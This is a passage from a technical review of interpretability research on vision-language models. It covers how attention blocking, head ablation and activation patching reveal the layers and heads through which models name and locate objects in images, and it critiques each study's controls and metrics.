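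Expressing layers as a percentage of model depth reduces the difference between LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL-3.5-8B. The midpoints of their ranges are 5.5 layers apart, and InternVL's greater depth accounts for about 1.75 of those layers, so about two thirds of the difference remains. The ranges also overlap between 44 and 53 per cent of depth. The labels "early to middle" and "middle to late" therefore exaggerate the contrast between these two models.

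The cause of the remaining difference is unclear. Both later models use a language model from the Qwen family, while LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna. They also have different vision encoders and training data, and draw much more accurate boxes. Training the same encoder with each language model would show whether the language model is responsible.

One possible explanation is that a model locates the object once the object's tokens have clear positions. To test when this happens, Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict each image token's row and column from its vector. The classifiers worked best at layer 12 or 13 in the LLaVA models, close to the layers where blocking harmed localisation most. In InternVL, however, they worked best at layer 7, or 19 per cent of the depth, well before the largest localisation losses. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap in Qwen2.5-VL-7B,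 where the classifiers peaked at layer 10, or 36 per cent of the depth. In these two models, localisation still depends on attention from the text to the object's tokens long after their positions have become easy to decode.

### Attention among image tokens

All of these experiments let image tokens attend to one another. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of blocking that attention in *NÜWA*, a paper on discarding image tokens to save computation. They divided the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B into four groups of eight. In each group, they stopped one set of tokens from attending to the image: the image tokens themselves, the text tokens, or the last token, from which the model predicts the next one. They then tested the model on GQA and on locating described objects in RefCOCO. The table shows the scores in per cent, and its columns name the tokens that were blocked from attending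 to the image.

| Layers blocked | Image tokens: GQA | Image tokens: RefCOCO | Text tokens: GQA | Text tokens: RefCOCO | Last token: GQA | Last token: RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.90 | 58.30 | 61.90 | 58.30 | 61.90 | 58.30 |
| 0–7 | 60.50 | 18.17 | 39.38 | 54.75 | 62.55 | 57.85 |
| 8–15 | 55.20 | 2.64 | 53.32 | 14.11 | 62.47 | 2.01 |
| 16–23 | 58.44 | 19.27 | 61.04 | 15.94 | 61.32 | 64.52 |
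| 24–31 | 58.81 | 19.31 | 61.12 | 15.08 | 62.12 | 59.10 |

Blocking attention between image tokens in layers 8–15 reduced the RefCOCO score from 58.30 to 2.64, but the GQA score only from 61.9 to 55.2. The text could still attend to every image token in every layer. Localisation therefore depends on attention between image tokens, which is not affected by blocking attention between the text and the object's box.

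Huang and colleagues explain this by proposing that image tokens combine their positions into a global frame of reference. Their work on discarding tokens provides some support. VisionZip, which reduces the number of image tokens, scored only 4.49 per cent on RefCOCO with 128 tokens. It gave the remaining tokens closely spaced position numbers. When Huang and colleagues spread these over the original range, the score rose to 21.39 per cent, while GQA improved by only 0.9 points.

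The results of the blocking experiment have other possible explanations. An image token that can't attend to other image tokens has little left to attend to except the system prompt, so its attention weights on the prompt rise sharply and may distort its vector. The high GQA scores make a complete breakdown unlikely, but precise coordinates may be more sensitive to distortion. The experiment also had no control that blocked a random selection of the connections between image tokens.

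Six of the twelve RefCOCO scores with attention blocked lie between 14 and 20 per cent, even though the blocks affect different tokens and layers. The damaged model may tend to give a default answer, such as a large box in the middle of the picture, which is sometimes close enough to count as correct. Scores near 2 per cent would then be worse than the default, perhaps because the model no longer writes valid coordinates. Measuring the share of unreadable answers and the average size of the predicted boxes would help test this.

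Blocking the text's attention to the whole image in layers 24–31 lowered the RefCOCO score to 15.08 per cent, but Schaumlöffel and colleagues found little effect when they blocked the text's attention only to the object in LLaVA's late layers. The two experiments used different datasets and blocked different numbers of layers, which may explain the different results. The model may also need to attend to image tokens outside the object to write the object's coordinates. Blocking attention only to the background would test this.

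Wu and colleagues studied attention between image tokens more directly, by hiding all the patches of one class from every image token. They chose images where the LLaVA-style models they had trained confused two classes, and tracked the errors with a simple classifier at each layer. When they hid the wrong class, such as "sky" in a photograph of a room, the misclassified ceiling tokens changed to the right class sooner. Hiding the correct class left more errors in the middle and late layers. They conclude that correctly classified tokens help move their neighbours towards the right label.

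The blocking results are segmentation maps for selected images, without an average over a test set, so they don't show how common the effect is. Because the block covered every layer, they also don't show which layers make the correction. The classifiers measure what information can be read from the vectors, but the model may not use all of it in its answers.

Wu and colleagues have stronger evidence that image tokens use one another as context. They trained a second version of each model in which image tokens could attend to one another in both directions. In the normal version with the CLIP encoder, the top-left token cannot attend to any other part of the image. In the two-way version, its classification accuracy was 14.35 percentage points higher. The advantage shrank for later tokens, which can already attend to many others in the normal version.

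These results limit what can be concluded from a text-to-box block, because the vectors inside the box partly depend on earlier exchanges with the rest of the picture. A large loss at a given layer shows where the text takes in information about the object, but the model may have identified the object and located its edges in earlier layers.

A small loss is also ambiguous, because the vision encoder may already have spread information about the object to the background. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision–Language Models* argues that this encoder signal is the main source of spatial information, and that relations represented at the object tokens inside the language model are secondary. If that is right, a model could still answer relation questions from background tokens when the text cannot attend to the object tokens. The paper's title and argument closely resemble those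 of the study by Cui and colleagues, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

### Does the model identify an object before it locates it?

Schaumlöffel and colleagues find that blocking attention in the early layers shared by naming and localisation harms both tasks, and that localisation also depends on some additional layers. They infer that the model first identifies the object and then works out where it is, but several other accounts predict the same results.

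Localisation may be the harder test. If a block lowers the IoU of a box from 0.95 to 0.85, the box fails the highest of the three thresholds and its score falls by a third. An equally small loss of information about the object's identity would probably leave the name unchanged. The extra layers may therefore refine a box that the model found before or while it identified the object.

The two processes could also run in parallel, with naming finishing earlier but neither depending on the other. In a separate experiment, Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that removing heads important for naming also harms localisation, which supports a dependence but doesn't establish the order.

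Redundancy is another possible explanation. Once other tokens hold enough information to name the object, blocking attention to the object's tokens no longer affects naming, even if the model is still using them to name it. This would fit the finding that naming stays largely stable under the blocks in the supplement. A nearly flat curve can't show where the model identifies an object.

The prompts differ too. The localisation prompt already contains the object's name, as in "Please provide the bounding box coordinates of the dog." The model has to match that name to a region, while in the naming task it has to produce the name. The abilities are related, but a model could match "dog" to the right region without first going through the steps it uses to list the dog among the objects in the picture.

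Huang and colleagues blocked attention to the image separately for the text tokens and the last token, which makes their results a useful test. When the text tokens could not attend to the image in layers 0–7, GQA fell by 22.5 points, but RefCOCO fell by only 3.6. If localisation depended on the information that the text tokens receive in these layers for answering questions, RefCOCO should have fallen much further. GQA questions are often about attributes and relations, so this is not a pure test of identification. The result is still evidence against a strict order in which the model must use the text tokens to identify the object in the first quarter of the network before it can locate it.

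A looser order is still possible in layers 8–15. Blocking the text tokens in these layers harmed both tasks, and the score on MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, fell from 64.7 to 46.39 per cent. But blocking only the last token in the same layers reduced the RefCOCO score to 2.01 per cent and did not harm GQA. The tasks therefore differ in the route the information takes as well as in depth. Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked all the tokens after the image together, so localisation may need the extra layers because it depends on direct access from the answer tokens, not because it involves a later step of reasoning.

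The layers where blocking attention does damage don't reveal when the model has an answer ready to output. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, blocking early and middle layers harmed answers about relations. But when Liu and colleagues passed the last prompt token's vector at each layer directly to the model's output stage, the correct relation became readable only after layer 19, or about 70 per cent of the depth. The information had evidently started to reach the text tokens long before it was in a form the model could output.

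A better test of the two-step account would compare the tasks object by object under the same block. If identification is a prerequisite, the model should rarely draw a correct box around an object it can no longer recognise. The test would also make the tasks similar in difficulty, for example by asking which quarter of the image contains the object instead of its exact box. If blocking the extra layers no longer lowers accuracy on this easier question, those layers probably improve the precision of the box. If it still lowers accuracy, and the model can recognise objects without those layers, the case for a separate localisation step becomes much stronger.

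## Experiments that switch off the heads that look at the object

Blocking attention in whole layers doesn't show which heads carry an object's information to the answer. Qwen3-VL-8B has 32 heads in each of its 36 layers, or 1,152 in total. Testing each one on thousands of images would take a lot of compute, so researchers usually work in two steps. They first score every head by how much attention it gives to the box tokens, which takes only ordinary runs of the model. They then disable the highest-scoring heads together and check whether performance falls further than when they disable the same number of randomly chosen heads.

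An earlier study, *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024), measured how much attention each head gave to the image tokens inside a question's bounding box, without switching any heads off. Some heads attended to the image more when the question was about an object. These measurements show where a head attends, but not whether the model needs that head. Schaumlöffel and colleagues and Liu and colleagues disable heads, but they rank them by activation patching instead of attention.

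### Localization heads

In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for heads whose attention maps outline the object that a text describes. For 1,000 image-description pairs from RefCOCO, they recorded the attention from the last text token to every image token.

Their first criterion was the attention sum, the share of a head's attention that goes to the image as a whole. They averaged it over all the pairs and kept the heads above a threshold, which was 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The second was spatial entropy, which measures how scattered the attention is. They marked every patch with above-average attention, joined neighbouring marked patches into clusters, and computed

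$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the marked patches that belong to cluster $i$. A map with a single cluster has an entropy of 0, two equal clusters give 0.69, and four give 1.39. For each pair, Kang and colleagues selected the ten heads with the lowest entropy, and then ranked the heads by how often they had been among the ten.

Neither criterion uses the true box, so a head that always attends to the same corner could also rank highly. The released code removes one such case, heads that concentrate on the bottom row of the image. Kang and colleagues checked the maps against the true outlines of the objects. The maps of higher-ranked heads overlapped more with the object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model.

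Kang and colleagues needed the attention maps of only three heads to draw a box around the object. They smoothed the maps, added them together, kept the strongest region and put a rectangle around it. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, 86.5 per cent of these boxes reached an IoU of 0.5 on RefCOCO's validation images, compared with 87.0 per cent for Shikra-7B, a model trained to write boxes. Huang and colleagues measured only 58.3 per cent on RefCOCO for the boxes that LLaVA-1.5-7B writes itself. If the two set-ups are comparable, the boxes drawn from the attention maps are more accurate than those the model writes.

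Kang and colleagues varied the number of heads and the selection criteria, but they didn't disable any heads in the model, which is a reason for caution about what these heads do. A head may outline the dog accurately while the model gets the dog's coordinates through other heads.

### Scoring a head by its attention to the box

*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (Park, Choi and colleagues, August 2026) added the missing test. In text models, retrieval heads are a small set of heads that carry a relevant passage from a long text to the answer. Park and colleagues looked for heads that do the same with a region of an image, and called them visual retrieval heads.

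They scored head $h$ of layer $l$ on an image $s$ with

$$\Theta_{l,h}(s) = \frac{1}{|Q_s|}\sum_{t \in Q_s} \Phi_{j \in K_s}\big[\alpha_{l,h}(t,j)\big],$$

and combined the results over all the images:

$$\bar\Theta_{l,h} = \Omega_{s}\big[\Theta_{l,h}(s)\big].$$

Here $\alpha_{l,h}(t,j)$ is the weight with which token $t$ attends to token $j$, and $K_s$ is the set of box tokens, which includes every patch that overlaps the box. The formula leaves three choices open:

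- **The query tokens $Q_s$** can be the tokens of the prompt or those of the model's answer.
- **The aggregation over the box $\Phi$** can be the sum of the weights on all box tokens. It can also be 1 if the token with the most attention is in the box and 0 otherwise.
- **The aggregation over images $\Omega$** can be the average score or the share of images on which the head ranks among the best.

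Suppose a head has the following attention weights while the model writes three answer tokens for each of two images.

| | Attention to the box at each answer token | Most attended token in the box? | Among the top 20 heads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 | yes, yes, no | yes |
| Image B | 0.20, 0.10, 0.00 | yes, no, no | no |

With sums, the head scores 0.30 on image A and 0.10 on image B, averaging 0.20. With the yes/no rule, it scores 2/3 and 1/3, averaging 0.50. Counting how often the head is in the top 20 also gives 0.50, because it is in the top 20 on one of the two images. Park and colleagues chose answer tokens, sums and averages, so they would score this head 0.20.

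The sum doesn't correct for the size of the box. A head that spreads half its attention evenly over the whole image would also score 0.20 if the boxes covered 40 per cent of the image on average. A high score can therefore reflect general attention to the image as well as attention to the object.

The scoring needs few annotations. Park and colleagues used 200 images per model, but 5 to 10 were enough to find nearly the same top 20 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Removing heads chosen by scoring attention from one random answer token did about as much damage as removing heads chosen using all the answer tokens.

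### What the models lose without these heads

Park and colleagues disabled the top 20 heads, or 2.6 per cent of the heads in a model with 784 and 1.7 per cent in one with 1,152. The table shows the percentage of RefCOCO boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5.

| Model | Intact | 20 random heads disabled | Top 20 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 86.1 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 91.1 | 20.4 |
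| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 92.5 | 8.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 32.1 |
| Magma-8B | 68.8 | 64.0 | 7.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | 85.8 | 77.8 | 5.0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 73.6 | 73.2 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 93.0 | 91.6 | 21.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 90.0 | 86.8 | 11.4 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 86.4 | 85.8 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision | 74.2 | 73.8 | 18.0 |

The paper's abstract reports losses of up to 80 points, but InternVL3-8B lost 84.8. The abstract also mentions eleven models and five benchmarks, though only the first four models in the table were tested on all five. Losses were also large on the other four benchmarks, RefCOCO+, RefCOCOg, Toloka and RefSpatialBench. On Toloka, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 67.4 to 1.1 per cent.

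Disabling five heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered its RefCOCO score only from 86.2 to 79.3 per cent, but disabling ten lowered it to 9.7 per cent. The second five may have compensated for the loss of the first five, or they may matter more. Disabling only the second five would help distinguish these explanations.

Disabling the heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems to affect the box's location more than its format. Most of the model's wrong answers were readable boxes in the wrong place, and unreadable answers remained rare. Format failures therefore don't explain most of its errors, but Park and colleagues report this breakdown for no other model.

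To test whether the heads matter for other tasks, they disabled the heads found on RefCOCO while the four main models answered questions from seven benchmarks on attributes, spatial relations, counting and mathematics with pictures. Every score fell, by between 9.4 and 41.3 points, while disabling random heads changed scores by less than 5 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on CountBenchQA, a counting benchmark, fell from 83.9 to 61.5 per cent. The losses were mostly smaller than for bounding boxes, perhaps because many of these questions don't require an exact location or because some answers can be guessed.

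The heads are also in similar positions in models that share a language model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B have different vision encoders but both build on Qwen2.5-7B. Their lists for RefCOCO have 15 of 20 heads in common, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which both build on Qwen3-8B, share 18 of 20. In each pair, disabling heads in one model at the positions listed for the other did nearly as much damage as disabling the heads on its own list. The language model probably had heads suited to this role before it was trained on images, or at least heads that image training could easily adapt.

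Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B both build on Llama 3. With the heads found in LLaVA-NeXT switched off, Magma got none of its 500 boxes right, compared with 7.8 per cent with its own top 20 switched off. Even badly placed boxes usually overlap a few large objects by enough to count, so a score of exactly zero may mean that Magma no longer wrote readable boxes.

### What "masking" a head removes

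Park and colleagues' "masking" sets the head's entire output to zero before the model adds it to the residual stream, and leaves the attention mask unchanged. The head in the worked example gives 20 per cent of its attention to the box, so zeroing its output also removes the information it gathered with the other 80 per cent. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), a study of long documents with images, instead sets the attention weights to zero after the softmax. If every weight in a head is zero, its output is zero too, so the two methods have the same effect.

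The share of attention outside the box may be much larger than in the example. Park and colleagues report that between 0 and 4 per cent of heads score above 0.005, depending on the model. If the scores are plain sums, as in the formula, most of the top 20 heads in at least one model give the box less than 0.5 per cent of their attention. The researchers may have divided the sums by the number of box tokens, which would explain the small values, but the formula doesn't include that step.

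The zeroing presumably also removes the head's output at image positions, since the description doesn't limit it to answer tokens. At those positions, the head may help image tokens exchange information. Huang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B depends heavily on that exchange for localisation, so disrupting it could cause some of the damage.

Park and colleagues also leave out the top heads and average the attention of the remaining ones, and the resulting maps no longer highlight the object. Since the omitted heads were chosen for their attention to the box, average attention to the box should fall even if the model didn't use those heads.

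Some researchers have used narrower interventions. Kim and colleagues replaced a head's image keys and values with averages from 100 other photographs, so the head could still use the text normally. *MLLMs Know When Before Speaking* (2026) blocked attention between video and text in one head at a time, and measured how much worse the model got at finding when an event happens. For most heads, this made almost no difference. Both interventions affect all the visual tokens, not only those of an object.

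*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) comes closest to a box-only test. It studies questions that require comparing two images, and blocks only the attention from the second image to the first in the highest-scoring heads. Two variants keep the heads' total attention on the first image the same, but spread it evenly or shuffle it among that image's tokens. This avoids the extra weight that an ordinary block puts on other tokens.

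No published experiment appears to block only the box tokens for one head at a time and measure the effect on localisation. Such a test could also miss information about the object, because the vision encoder can spread it far beyond the box. This happened in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), where a model had to name the letter of a shape on a blank canvas. The model still named the letter in 100 per cent of cases when the box around the shape was hidden from every text token in every layer, and in 84.2 per cent when every image token closer to that shape than to any other was hidden.

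A head could therefore collect information about an object from patches outside the object's box. Zeroing the head would remove that information, but blocking only its attention to the box would not. To measure how much comes from inside and outside the box, a researcher could compare zeroing the same 20 heads, blocking their attention to only the box, and blocking their attention to all the image tokens except the box.

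### Which random heads make a fair comparison

Disabling 20 random heads shows how much damage to expect from disabling any 20 heads. The effect was small in most of Park and colleagues' tests, but not all. It lowered LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B's score on RefCOCO by 8 points and InternVL3.5-8B's score on RefSpatialBench, which has only 100 questions, by 10 points. In both tests, disabling the top heads lowered the score far more.

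A stricter control would draw the random heads from the same layers as the top heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the top 20 heads are all in layers 14–19, six of the model's 28 layers. If the random heads come from the whole model, only about four of the 20 will be in these layers, so the comparison can't show whether the damage comes from removing these particular heads or from removing so many heads in a narrow part of the network. For its own task, *Seen but Unsaid* uses ten random sets matched by layer and three sets matched by attention.

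Matching by attention matters because the top heads may differ from random ones only in how much they attend to the image. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports the effect of disabling 20 heads that contribute strongly to vision in general. The share of captions that a judging model rated as accurate fell from 83 to 66 per cent, while question-answering accuracy stayed at 68 per cent. These effects are far milder than the collapse in localisation, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

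### Does choosing the scoring rule inflate the loss?

Park and colleagues chose their scoring rule partly by its results. They changed one of the three choices at a time, disabled the top 20 heads under each rule, and compared the remaining accuracy on RefCOCO. Lower accuracy means the rule found heads that matter more.

| Model | Chosen rule | Prompt tokens instead of answer tokens | Most attended token instead of sum | Frequency instead of average |
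|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.5 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 | 22.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 8.8 | 15.8 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 32.0 | 45.7 | 64.0 | 37.6 |

Picking the rule with the largest drop can overstate that drop by chance, as can picking the peak of a layer curve. The effect must be tiny here, because the losses are between 58 and 85 points, while each score has a standard error of about half a point or less with 8,611 test images. Park and colleagues also select the individual heads by attention, not by how much the score drops when they are switched off. This avoids the larger bias that comes from searching hundreds of heads for those that lower the score most when switched off.

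The results on new data support this. Including or leaving out the 200 images used to score the heads changed accuracy by no more than about 0.1 points. The seven additional models are a better test, because the rule was chosen without them and their 500 test images were separate from the scoring images. These models lost 85 per cent of their original accuracy on average, compared with 81 per cent for the four models used to choose the rule.

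The choice does affect comparisons between kinds of heads. Park and colleagues report that disabling visual retrieval heads does more damage than disabling localization heads or three other published sets, but they ran this comparison on the same benchmark and models that they used to choose their rule. The other sets had no such advantage, and some came from methods designed for reading text.

The chosen rule isn't always the best one. With five heads disabled, the prompt-token rule reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 56.1 per cent, while the chosen rule left it at 79.3. With 50 heads disabled, the prompt-token rule also did more damage in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Park and colleagues conclude that the choice of query tokens matters a great deal and the other two choices matter little. The table doesn't fully support this, since replacing the sum made the largest difference in InternVL3.5-8B.

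### Redirecting attention instead of removing it

Disabling a head tests whether the model needs it. In June 2026, Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, tested whether heads can control what a model describes. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips with six panels in a row and asked about each panel in turn. Their gaze score is the average attention from the last prompt token to the panel in question:

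$$\text{GazeScore}(l,h) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}^{(l,h)},$$

where $A_{k,k}^{(l,h)}$ is the attention that head $h$ of layer $l$ gives to panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$. A head that always attends to the first panel gets little credit, because only one of the six questions is about that panel. The 100 heads with the highest scores were mostly in layers 20–28. While the model described a strip, their attention moved from panel to panel along with the text.

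Gandikota and Bau redirected these heads to one panel by adding a large number to the heads' attention scores for that panel and subtracting it for the others. They then asked a general question about the strip. The answer matched the chosen panel in 83.1 per cent of 3,000 tests, compared with 16.7 per cent expected from guessing. When they redirected 100 random heads from layers 20–35 instead, the answer matched in 14.6 per cent.

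Redirecting a head reduces its attention weights on the text, so Gandikota and Bau's statement that attention to the text is untouched is true only of the scores. Adding 10 to a score multiplies its term in the softmax by about 22,000, which leaves almost no weight for text. The same happens in the random heads, so the loss of attention to text can't explain why the gaze heads steer the answer. It may explain why redirecting every head in the model destroyed the output, since no head could then attend properly to the question.

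The choice of random heads greatly affected the comparison. When Gandikota and Bau drew them from all heads with gaze scores below the median, the control result rose from 14.6 to 38.6 per cent. The gaze heads' advantage shrank from 68.5 to 44.5 points but remained large.

The same heads worked on photographs. When Gandikota and Bau directed them to the bounding box of a COCO object and asked the model to name the main object in that part of the image, it answered correctly in 76.5 per cent of cases, compared with 25.9 per cent when they used random heads. The success rate was 80.3 per cent for large objects and 61.7 per cent for small ones, whose boxes contain few tokens.

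Heads that outline an object may not be the best ones for steering. Gandikota and Bau also selected heads by Kang and colleagues' criteria and redirected them in the same way as the gaze heads. Redirecting ten of these heads steered 24.3 per cent of the answers, compared with 45.3 per cent for ten gaze heads, and the two sets shared only one head. With 100 heads, the rates were 60.2 and 83.1 per cent.

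In LLaVA-1.5-13B, redirecting gaze heads worked in at most 39.0 per cent of cases, even though Kang and colleagues found heads in this model that outline objects very well. Gandikota and Bau suggest that steering works when developers train the vision encoder together with the language model, which LLaVA's developers did not do. Low resolution may also be a reason, since padding a row of six square panels to a square and shrinking it to 336 pixels leaves each panel with about four by four patches.

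### Heads whose removal makes answers more faithful to the image

Disabling heads can also improve an answer. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (January 2026) studies models that repeat a false number from the prompt. For example, a model that correctly counts three waterlilies may describe four when asked to "describe the four waterlilies". The researchers disabled each head separately and ranked the heads by how often this changed the answer from the false count to the true one. They then disabled the top three or ten heads together. The table shows the percentage of answers with each count when the prompt gave a false number.

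| | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Janus-Pro-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| True count, intact model | 45.7 | 37.7 | 30.5 |
| True count, random heads removed | 48.5 | 39.0 | 34.0 |
| True count, selected heads removed | 77.8 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| False count, intact model | 42.6 | 56.5 | 64.1 |
| False count, selected heads removed | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10.2 |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, so removing just any heads from those layers does not explain the improvement. Choosing heads by their effect on counting probably inflates the counting results somewhat, but a separate test on colours avoids this problem. When the prompt named the wrong colour, removing the same heads reduced the share of answers that repeated it from 99.0 to 4.8 per cent in LLaVA-OneVision, from 79.7 to 20.3 in Qwen2-VL and from 85.2 to 44.6 in Janus-Pro.

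The study's mean ablation replaces a head's output at every position with the average over all positions in the same input, whereas other researchers average over many inputs. The average can so still contain information about that input's image and prompt. Taken literally, the formula also gives early positions information from later ones, which the causal mask normally prevents.

A score based on attention to the box would probably have missed many of these heads. The most influential head in each model is in the first layer. In LLaVA-OneVision, this head attends almost entirely to nearby text. In Janus-Pro, it attends mainly to the image. Removing it alone corrected 31 per cent of Janus-Pro's false counts, so a head that attends to the image can make the answer less faithful to what the image shows.

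Removing a head also changes what later heads receive. In LLaVA-OneVision, the share of answer tokens' attention that went to the image in layer 2 rose by 12 percentage points after the removal. Such changes in other heads may explain some of the improvement, and they could also explain part of the damage when researchers disable visual retrieval heads.

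## Experiments that put the object's information back

A drop in performance after a knockout does not show that the blocked connection carries the answer in normal use. Conversely, a model may normally rely on a connection and still perform just as well without it, because the same information is available elsewhere.

A component is necessary if the model fails without it, and sufficient if the information it carries is enough to produce the answer. Suppose the last token normally gets "dog" from the image tokens, but the question tokens also hold that information. Each source is then sufficient, but neither is necessary. A researcher who blocked them one at a time would see no drop in accuracy and might conclude that the model uses neither.

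Activation patching can test whether information is sufficient to change the model's answer, whereas knockouts test whether it is necessary. The researcher runs the model on two images, copies chosen internal values from the first run into the second, and lets the second run finish. If the second run's answer moves towards the answer for the first image, the copied values contained information that the model can use from that point on.

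### Two routes from the image to the answer

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (July 2026) combines both methods, mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B. The model had to name an object, say how two objects are related, or say where an object is in the frame. In the third task, which the paper calls localisation, the model answers with a single word such as "left" or "top" rather than a bounding box.

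The researchers used drawings of coloured shapes as well as photographs, and paired each image with another that has a different answer to the same question. For relations and positions in photographs, the second image was the mirror image of the first. They kept only pairs that the model answered correctly both times. They then copied the vectors of all the image tokens, the question tokens or the last token from one run into the other, and computed a restoration score:

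$$\text{restoration} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{partner}} - p_{\text{original}}}.$$

Each $p$ is the probability the model gives to the partner image's correct answer when run on the original image, on the partner, or on the original with patching. Suppose the model gives "right" a probability of 0.05 for a photograph and 0.95 for its mirror image. If patching raises the first probability to 0.86, the score is 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.9.

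In one test, the researchers replaced the question tokens' vectors in every layer and left the image tokens unchanged, so the question tokens and image tokens contradicted each other. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched each source.

| Task | Shapes: question tokens | Shapes: image tokens | Photographs: question tokens | Photographs: image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 0.0 | 100.0 | 3.3 | 96.7 |
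| Relation | 98.0 | 2.0 | 91.4 | 8.6 |
| Position in the frame | 0.0 | 100.0 | 89.9 | 10.1 |

The answer depended on the image tokens for naming and on the question tokens for relations, since the question tokens already held the information by the middle layers. The route for positions differed between drawings and photographs, perhaps because a photograph contains other objects and the model first has to find the right one. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the question tokens had more effect on naming.

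Knockouts on the same model led to a different conclusion about naming. Blocking the last token's attention to the image in every layer raised naming accuracy on photographs by 1.4 points, so from knockouts alone, the direct route from the image to the last token would have seemed irrelevant. Blocking the question tokens' attention to the image lowered accuracy by 2.7 points for naming, 34.9 for relations and 18.3 for positions.

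A third experiment helps reconcile these results. The researchers gave the model an image of random noise and inserted the question tokens' vectors from a run on the real photograph. The model still correctly identified 81.9 per cent of the objects, 94.9 per cent of the relations and 95.8 per cent of the positions. The question tokens therefore contain enough information for the model to name most objects, even though its answer matches the image tokens when the two disagree.

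That last condition limits the conclusion about normal use, because in an ordinary run the two sources agree and both may contribute. A score based on probabilities can also hide the weaker source's effect. If the image tokens give the right answer a lead of 10 logits over its only alternative and the question tokens reduce that lead to 7, the probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9991.

The direct route may also run through special tokens, such as the marker that opens the model's turn, which the researchers neither blocked nor patched. Kim and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5 the meaning of the question first reaches this marker and the last token, and image information then reaches both. The marker could therefore pass the object's name to the last token when the last token can't attend to the image.

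LLaVA-1.5-7B fits the account less well. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* reports the same patching pattern for this model, except that the question tokens also matter for positions in drawings. Yet stopping the question tokens from attending to the image reduced the model's accuracy at naming shapes from 100 to 24.5 per cent, the same as its score without an image, even though the last token could still attend to the image. Either the spare route works in only one direction in this model, or the block damaged the question tokens in some other way.

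Whether information counts as restored also depends on the scoring. In the noise experiment with drawings, the model's first choice for the shape's position was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, so the restoration score was only 0.08. The researchers still counted accuracy as 100 per cent, because the right answer always had the highest probability among the four permitted answers. The information was available, but the model would not have given the right answer without being restricted to those four.

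### Which tokens to patch

Patching the wrong tokens can hide a real effect. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) used pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. At one layer, they replaced the model's vectors with those from a run on a normal yellow banana, and counted how often the answer changed from the visible colour to the usual one. They tested nine models on 100 images each.

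Replacing the vectors of all tokens changed 60 to 84 per cent of the answers in this way. Replacing only the last token's vector, a common choice in work on text models, changed 0 to 1 per cent. Replacing only the image tokens' vectors had nearly the full effect in most models, though in Qwen2-VL-7B it changed 57 per cent of the answers, compared with 82 per cent for all tokens. Replacing only the text tokens' vectors changed at most 2 per cent.

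The last token may still receive the colour, despite the last-token result. It can attend to the blue banana again in every later layer, which may undo the replacement. A patch at a single layer therefore has the same weakness as a knockout at a single layer.

### Copying one head at a time

Schaumlöffel and colleagues used patching to look for the attention heads that carry an object's information. They paired each of 50 photographs with an inpainted copy that lacked the object. Then, one head at a time, they copied the activations at the prompt tokens from the run with the object into the run without it. InternVL-3.5-8B has 1,152 heads, so this takes 57,600 patched runs per task, which helps explain why they used so few images.

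For localisation, the model had to give the object's bounding box. For naming, the prompt was "Is there a motorcycle in the image?" rather than a request for a list, because a list can name the objects in any order, which makes the probability of each name hard to compare between runs.

They scored each run by the perplexity of the correct answer, leaving out predictable tokens such as the brackets around coordinates. From the perplexities without the object, with it and after patching, they computed the mediation fraction:

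$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{source}}}.$$

Suppose the perplexity is 6 without the object, 2 with it, and 3 after patching. The patch removes 3 of the 4 points of difference between the two runs, so the mediation fraction is 3/4 = 0.75. A value of 0 means that patching the head removed none of the difference, and 1 means that it removed all of it.

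The fraction is negative when patching makes the correct answer less likely. For example, it is −0.5 if perplexity rises from 6 to 8. This can happen when a head's output from the original photograph doesn't fit the rest of the run, which still represents an empty scene. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found many negative values, especially in InternVL.

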